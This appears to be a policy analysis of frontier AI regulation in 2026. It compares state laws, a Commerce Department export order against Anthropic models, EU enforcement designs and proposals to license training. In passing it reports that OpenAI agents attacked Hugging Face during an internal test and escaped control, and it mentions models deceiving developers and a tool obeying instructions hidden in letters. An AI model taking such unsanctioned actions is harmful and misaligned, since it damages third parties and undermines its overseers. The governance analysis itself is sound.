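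Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both bills, told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the attack. He is probably right, because that bill would have required developers to report within 72 hours if the risk of critical harm demonstrably increased because a model acted on its own initiative or a developer's controls failed critically. The requirement would have applied even if nobody had been hurt. OpenAI could still have disputed whether the risk had increased, but the bill would also have required developers to undergo yearly outside audits and be able to shut a model down.

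In a 2025 press release, Wiener's office listed major cyberattacks and loss of model control among the incidents that SB 53 would make reportable. The final text made loss of control reportable only if it caused death or injury, which excluded the Hugging Face attack.

No amendment appears to have followed OpenAI's request. The legislature's session ended ten days later, and the next begins on 7 December. Newsom's office says SB 53 "was designed to be updated", but its yearly review concerns which models and developers the law applies to. Changing what counts as an incident would take a new bill.

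### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The legislature's version would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed this ban and brought the law close to California's SB 53. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California. Repeated violations carry penalties of up to $3 million.

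New York's new AI office belongs to the Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers. The department has also licensed cryptocurrency businesses since 2015, and its cybersecurity rules already require financial firms to report serious incidents within 72 hours. The department charges firms for the cost of supervising them, and the new office can do the same with frontier developers. The office can also make rules, so the state may be able to adapt some requirements without waiting for its legislature.

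New York has therefore given its existing financial regulator a new mandate, which covers companies for reasons unrelated to finance. The department's examiners know how to check whether a company follows its own controls, which should help when they ask who can access a model's weights or how a test environment connects to the internet. They would need different specialists to judge whether a model can design a virus. California's arrangement has the same weakness, since its Office of Emergency Services mostly deals with fires, floods and earthquakes.

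Illinois goes further by listing development among the activities that bring a company under regulation and by requiring yearly outside audits, Huxiu reports. The audits could matter a great deal because a compulsory auditor would not need the developer's permission, though much would still depend on what the law lets the auditor examine. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI decided whether to give METR and Redwood Research access, and the two organizations agreed not to assess how effective its safeguards had been. The main disclosure duties in these state laws still begin when a developer deploys a model, according to Huxiu.

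*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey's comparison of the three laws for the American Enterprise Institute, defends their emphasis on compulsory disclosure as the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. *Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, makes a similar case, warning that governments that act too early may lock in rules that do not work, while those that wait may leave people unprotected. SB 53 is supposed to ease this problem by producing evidence. Companies design and disclose their own precautions, and public bodies check the disclosures.

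This is a sensible start, but it depends on the evidence reaching the government. In the summer of 2026, the public learned about the attacks mainly because victims and developers chose to disclose them. Singer and colleagues accept that California needs to ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents, and they want the state to strengthen its ability to evaluate models. A lower reporting threshold would be an improvement with few drawbacks, since a company can report an escape without admitting that it broke the law. The main drawback is that officials would have to sort through more reports of minor events.

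### How Washington withdrew two models

The federal government has no comparable law on frontier models. In early June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order creating a voluntary scheme for the government to examine leading models up to 30 days before release. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, notes that the order expressly bars mandatory licensing or clearance. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) reports that export controls soon followed.

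On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic that foreign nationals could not use its two newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, without US approval. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) explains that the ban extended to foreign employees of American companies. Anthropic had no way to check the nationality of so many users, so it suspended both models for everyone. On 26 June the government let it release Mythos 5 again with restricted access. Commerce lifted the directive on 30 June, and Anthropic restored the models on 1 July.

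Commerce relied on the Export Administration Regulations, which control the transfer of sensitive goods and technology to foreigners. Under these regulations, the department can tell a single company that it needs a licence without first making a public rule. Commerce had already used this power to block sales of advanced chips to China. According to Lawfare, a site on law and national security, the order was the first time the government had enforced export controls to restrict access to an AI model. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) also calls the order unprecedented, because it targeted the mere use of a model.

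The legal basis is open to serious doubt. When a foreign customer uses Claude, the model's weights stay on a server, typically in the United States, and only the questions and answers cross the border. Tech Policy Press describes this as access to a capability without possession of the technology. Commerce could reply that releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country can count as a "deemed export". The Harvard Law Review's analysis finds this argument strained. A model's answers do not exist until somebody asks for them, and the department has said that potential access alone is not a release.

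The Commerce Department could have had a stronger legal basis if it had placed model weights on its list of controlled technology. The Biden administration had written a rule to do that, but the department announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule. Sanctions law would be no easier to use against an American developer, because it generally requires a threat that comes substantially from abroad.

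### A power with no published standard

Commerce published no test that the two models had failed, no level of danger that would justify a ban, and no conditions that Anthropic could meet to have it lifted. Small Wars Journal's *America’s AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarises the complaint of Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor who wrote about the order for Lawfare. In his view, officials can exert great control over frontier models on national security grounds, but no consistent body of law governs when they do so or what test they apply.

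Anthropic had little procedural protection either. Congress has exempted most export control decisions from the usual requirements of public comment and judicial review. A company can still argue that Commerce exceeded its statutory authority or violated the Constitution, but it has fewer ways to challenge such an order than a developer would have with an FTC order. Commerce lifted the directive before any court had settled whether it was lawful.

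The lack of a standard also made it impossible to tell whether the order was about safety. Just Security finds it unclear why the government singled out Anthropic's models and notes speculation that an earlier quarrel played a part. In February the president had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company refused to drop contract terms against domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. Officials may have had good evidence that the models were dangerous, but outsiders had no published test for comparing them with competitors' models.

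OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. In October Lawfare published *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, which argues that the voluntary scheme and the export order together amount to licensing in practice. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, similarly calls the scheme "voluntary" in name only.

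This is a persuasive account of the pressure on companies. A developer that has watched a competitor lose two products overnight has a strong reason to ask permission, even if the executive order says it need not. But in a normal licensing system, applicants know what they have to prove and when a decision is due, and they can appeal. Alasdair Phillips-Robins, a policy researcher quoted by Gizmodo, says that export laws "are not a roving license to ban unsafe products" and that the administration should ask Congress for a law on dangerous models.

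The order did work faster than the other measures can. Anthropic withdrew both models within about a day, and no one had to prove an injury or finish an investigation first. A government would want a power that fast if a model were helping people make weapons.

Export controls would be an unreliable safeguard because they apply only when a foreigner gets access. They could bar a foreign user from asking a chatbot for help, but an American could still ask it for the same help. They could disrupt work on a secret model by barring foreign employees from it, but the laboratory could carry on with American staff. Nine days after Commerce lifted its order, OpenAI's own agents began an attack on Hugging Face during an internal test. The nationality of the people using the model had nothing to do with the attack.

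## Whether to extend existing mandates or create a new regulator

The Commerce Department issued its June 2026 order to Anthropic quickly, but without a published standard. A law on frontier models could set a standard and still let the government act quickly. Officials, companies and scholars disagree about whether this requires a new regulator or only better laws for existing regulators.

### The argument for a new mandate

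The case has four premises:

1. The gravest risks from frontier models arise while developers build and test them.
2. Existing mandates apply to personal data, consumers or particular uses of a model.
3. Courts will not let regulators stretch those mandates far enough to cover building and testing.
4. Remedies that follow the harm come too late if the harm is irreversible.

If all four are true, a legislature should give some public body power over how developers build and test frontier models. That body could be part of an existing regulator; New York, for example, put its AI office inside the department that supervises banks.

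Critics of the premise about building and testing can argue that most harm comes from use. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) notes that many harmful uses of AI, such as identity fraud, are already illegal. It still proposes preventive rules for frontier systems, which might deceive their developers during training or help people make biological weapons. The attack on Hugging Face also began in a test. The premise is too broad, because people can commit fraud without a frontier model. But the argument still works with the narrower premise that only the developer can reduce some of the gravest risks.

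The premise that existing mandates do not cover AI developers directly has become less accurate since the EU, South Korea and California passed laws that do. Supporters of a new mandate answer that these laws are weakest where the danger is greatest, because the EU's law has a research exemption and California's gives the state no power to stop dangerous work. They are right, but legislatures could fix both weaknesses by amending the laws. The premise is stronger in Britain, which has no frontier AI law to amend.

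Courts have sometimes let regulators go further than companies expected. American judges applied unfairness law to data security in *Wyndham*, and the EU's Court of Justice let a competition authority consider privacy law. But both cases involved personal data, so neither shows that a court would accept an order about an unreleased model that has hurt nobody. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) interprets the US Supreme Court's recent rulings as an effort to shrink administration to a comprehensible size. If so, American agencies can expect less freedom. A new statute would show that Congress had authorised the power to issue such an order, though the same judges would interpret the statute and could still reject a vague order.

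The premise about remedies overlooks deterrence, since a company that fears a lawsuit may take more care. Tutt (2017), in *An FDA for Algorithms*, argues that lawsuits and reputation work too slowly for complex software because it is hard to trace a failure to the person responsible. This is convincing for irreversible harm, but it assumes that officials can recognise a dangerous model in advance. If their tests miss the danger, requiring approval before release delays useful products without preventing the harm.

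### Using and amending existing law

The least disruptive option is to keep today's regulators and amend their laws where necessary. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson prefers to start this way. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) favours light-touch federal legislation and notes that any bill has to survive a presidential veto. Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker of the House, wants even less from Congress, and said in September that companies have a responsibility to make AI safe (Saunders 2026, *AIPolitics 29*).

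An amendment can be short and precise. California could make escaped agents reportable by changing one definition. Britain's Parliament could give the AI Security Institute a legal right to see frontier models before release.

Tutt expects regulation through many agencies to fail even if each has adequate powers, because each would oversee a small share of algorithms and lack the expertise or motivation to do it consistently. He borrows this point from Oren Bar-Gill and Elizabeth Warren's case for the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. They argued that bank regulators had little interest in protecting borrowers despite having the authority, while the FTC was interested but lacked the authority. Similarly, a medicines regulator given power over frontier models would probably still spend most of its time on medicines.

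### A forum for existing regulators

Another option is to leave each regulator's powers unchanged and make the regulators work together. In *Closing the EU Enforcement Gap* (2026), Kai Zenner, an adviser in the European Parliament, and Maria Koomen, a technology analyst, count 171 EU digital laws and 315 bodies involved in carrying them out at EU level. As a first step, they propose an EU Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, modelled on Britain's.

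The forum would include the EU-level bodies for data protection, online platforms, AI, cybersecurity, telecoms, competition and digital finance. The European Commission would chair it without a vote, and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU institutions' own use of personal data, would run the secretariat. Members would share information, look for conflicts between their rules, write joint guidance and coordinate complex cross-border cases. Zenner and Koomen think the forum could start in 2027, but they accept that without binding powers it cannot close the enforcement gap by itself.

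Research on American agencies gives some support to this approach. Freeman and Rossi (2012) argue in *Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space* that overlapping powers have benefits because agencies can compete, contribute different expertise and compensate for one another's failures. Merging agencies may just move their disputes inside a single agency. After the September 2001 attacks, Congress combined more than 40 agencies into the Department of Homeland Security, but disputes over who handles drug trafficking continued.

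Freeman and Rossi also show how badly shared responsibility can work. Fifteen federal agencies have a role in food safety, and government auditors found in 2008 that their oversight was inconsistent and their coordination ineffective. To improve coordination, a law can require one agency to consult another, respond publicly to its comments, or get its agreement. Requiring agreement is risky because a company that wins over one agency can then block the others.

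*When we walk in the White House, we're joined at the hip*, a study of American agencies, cites research finding that most joint policymaking is voluntary. Shah (2018), in *Congress's Agency Coordination*, warns that requiring agencies to coordinate can make it unclear who in the executive branch is responsible for what, and can weaken the president's control over the branch.

A forum of existing regulators would help them spot a flaw that affects several sectors, but it would do little about a dangerous model that a developer keeps in-house, because none of them has power over such a model.

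### A European enforcement agency

As a second step, Zenner and Koomen propose a Digital Enforcement Agency with its own powers. The EU would create it by converting the European Health and Digital Executive Agency, which manages spending programmes. The conversion would coincide with the EU's 2028–2034 budget, partly to avoid the opposition that new EU bodies usually face.

The agency would enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models and the EU's main laws on large platforms. It could also take over cross-border GDPR cases if the Commission formally found that national enforcement had broken down. The agency could demand information, inspect premises, audit companies, and impose fines and remedies. The Commission would still decide which models pose systemic risk.

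Zenner and Koomen estimate that the agency would need 450 to 500 staff, about 350 of them from existing Commission teams. They assign 140 to general-purpose models and data processing, ten for each of about 14 companies. The Commission's AI Office had far fewer people working on AI safety in summer 2026. Each stage of a case would have a fixed deadline, and an oversight board would be told of any the agency missed.

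Their main reason for separating enforcement from the Commission is political pressure. The Commission negotiates with Washington on trade and security while enforcing EU law against American companies, and in 2025 it delayed decisions against Apple and Meta after US tariff threats. An agency with its own budget and leadership would be harder to pressure. Fees on the companies it supervises would fund part of that budget. However, the existing platform fee they cite is a share of net income, so a loss-making developer might pay nothing under the same formula.

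EU law also limits what such an agency may decide. Under the *Meroni* doctrine, which the Court of Justice established in 1958 and relaxed in 2014, the EU can delegate discretion to an agency only within precise limits. Checking whether a developer filed a report fits easily within those limits, but deciding how much pandemic risk is acceptable does not. Zenner and Koomen admit that their design reduces the constitutional tension without resolving it. Their third step, a treaty change to permit fully independent enforcement agencies, would need the agreement of all 27 member states.

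A new agency would change who enforces the AI Act, but not its scope. Developers could still invoke the exemption for research before release, as they can against the Commission. The Act requires the Commission to assess by August 2029 whether a dedicated agency is needed, and legislators could reconsider the exemption at the same time.

### Approval before release

Tutt's proposal would go further by requiring some products to get approval before they reach the market. He wants an agency modelled on the US Food and Drug Administration, with authority over dangerous algorithms in any product. Developers of the most dangerous kinds would have to show that their algorithm is safe and effective for its intended use, and that they have taken satisfactory measures against harmful misuse. The agency could also attach conditions to its approval, such as allowing a driving algorithm only on motorways.

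The analogy with medicines works well for a driving algorithm, because the agency can compare its accident rate with human drivers' rate. A general-purpose model has no single intended use and no obvious equivalent of an accident rate. The agency could test for particular dangers, such as help with biological weapons, but passing those tests would not show that the model was safe in general. Approval before sale also comes after training, so it would not cover a model the developer never releases.

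The AI Now Institute, a research organisation that studies the power of technology companies, warns that this kind of oversight could turn into "check-box certification" and could also distract officials from enforcing existing laws.

### Amodei's plan and the charge of capture

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wants American law to cover training as well as release. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, sets out principles for legislation on frontier developers:

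- developers would have to assess their models' risks;
- outsiders would test the models and audit the companies;
- independent evaluators would work inside the laboratories, with access similar to an employee's;
- the government could block risky training;
- a developer would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

He opposes a general pause in AI development. Anthropic had already asked Congress in June for binding rules, with penalties tied to a company's worldwide revenue. According to Quartz (2026), Anthropic wanted state laws to remain in force unless Congress passed a law at least as strict.

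A power to block training would deal with a dangerous unreleased model more directly than either Tutt's agency or the European one would. Because that power would be so large, the law would need a clear test for when to use it.

Amodei has an interest in the law because it would govern his company and its competitors. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, notes that he advertised Anthropic's voluntary adoption of some of the measures. Making them compulsory would therefore cost Anthropic less than it would cost a rival that has not started adopting them. But the government could also use its power to block Anthropic's next model.

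David Sacks, a technology investor who advises President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported. Here the phrase means that established companies shape the rules to suit themselves and keep out competitors. In October, Sacks had made a more specific criticism of a bill circulating in Congress, which he said Anthropic had written. The bill treated any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations as a frontier model. Sacks said it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", in a post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026).

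Sacks is right that a fixed threshold covers more companies as computing gets cheaper. But he also wrote that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, so part of his objection is to where the bill sets the threshold. California's threshold is ten times higher, and its heaviest duties apply only to developers with large revenues. Congress could do both and review the figures regularly. Amodei's commercial interest is a good reason to examine each provision closely, but does not show that any of them is bad.

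### What the designs would cost

| Cost | Amend existing laws | Add a forum | Create a body with powers over developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplication | Several agencies may examine the same model | Less, if members share their findings | Developers answer to one more authority |
| Delay | Little before release, but long disputes afterwards | Little for companies, though joint decisions take time | Possible waits before training or release |
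| Barriers to entry | Usually low | Usually low | High unless the law exempts small developers |
| Capture | Companies must influence several agencies | Similar, unless one member has a veto | Companies can concentrate on one agency |
| Loss of sector knowledge | None | None | Large if the body absorbs sector regulators, small if it consults them |

Barriers to entry depend mostly on fixed costs. Suppose an approval costs $20 million per model. That is 0.04% of annual revenue for a company that earns $50 billion, but 40% for one that earns $50 million. An exemption for small companies solves most of this problem, as long as small companies cannot build equally dangerous models. If they can, legislators have to choose between protecting competition and covering every company that builds dangerous models.

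The harm from delay depends on what happens when the regulator misses a deadline. OpenAI has proposed compulsory pre-release evaluation by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) notes that CAISI could not block a release under this proposal, and that developers could go ahead if it missed the deadline. An understaffed evaluator would then let dangerous models through. If a missed deadline counted as a refusal, the staff shortage would hold back safe models.

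A regulator can also come to depend on the companies it oversees. Few people understand frontier models well, and many of them move between government, research and industry. Singer and colleagues' November report on California's law for the Carnegie Endowment lists one contributor who now works at Anthropic, another at OpenAI and a third at the state office that receives incident reports. This overlap shows how small the pool of experts is, though it does not discredit the report. Freeman and Rossi think dividing authority among regulators should, in theory, make capture harder. Zenner and Koomen would require outside advisers to disclose commercial ties and to wait before advising on a former client.

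Sector knowledge is the easiest of these to protect. A new body could examine the model and leave its uses to the regulators that understand them. If a medicines regulator found that a hospital tool followed instructions hidden in referral letters, it could pass the case to the new body, which could order the developer to fix the model for every customer. The two regulators would probably need only a duty to consult each other, not a veto.

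### Disagreements about facts and about values

Some of these disputes are about facts, and better evidence could narrow them. Incident reports would show how often agents escape during tests. A few years of compulsory audits in Illinois should show what audits cost and whether they find anything. Researchers could also measure how a computing threshold affects start-ups.

Other factual questions are much harder to settle in advance. Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that making the risks very small would take many years of slower development, and therefore probably an agreement with China. He reads Amodei as believing that the right choices within the United States could be enough. Their disagreement depends largely on how long it will take to make very capable AI safe, which nobody yet knows. Waiting for an answer is also risky because, as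 LawAI points out, governments need years to build the capacity to oversee such systems.

People who agreed on all the facts could still disagree about how much delay to a useful medicine is justified by a small reduction in the chance of mass death, and about who should decide. Zenner and Koomen want to protect enforcement from politicians, while the Supreme Court's majority in *Slaughter* thought an elected president must be able to dismiss the officials in charge. Some opponents of regulation see government control over research as the main danger. The R Street Institute's *The Sanders-Casar “Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act” is AI Authoritarianism* (2026) makes this objection to a bill that would go much further than Amodei's plan.

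Deciding who bears the burden of proof is also partly a question of values. Under an approval system like the one for medicines, a developer must show that its model is safe before releasing it, whereas under consumer law the developer can continue unless an agency shows likely injury. When the evidence about a model is poor, the burden of proof may decide the case.
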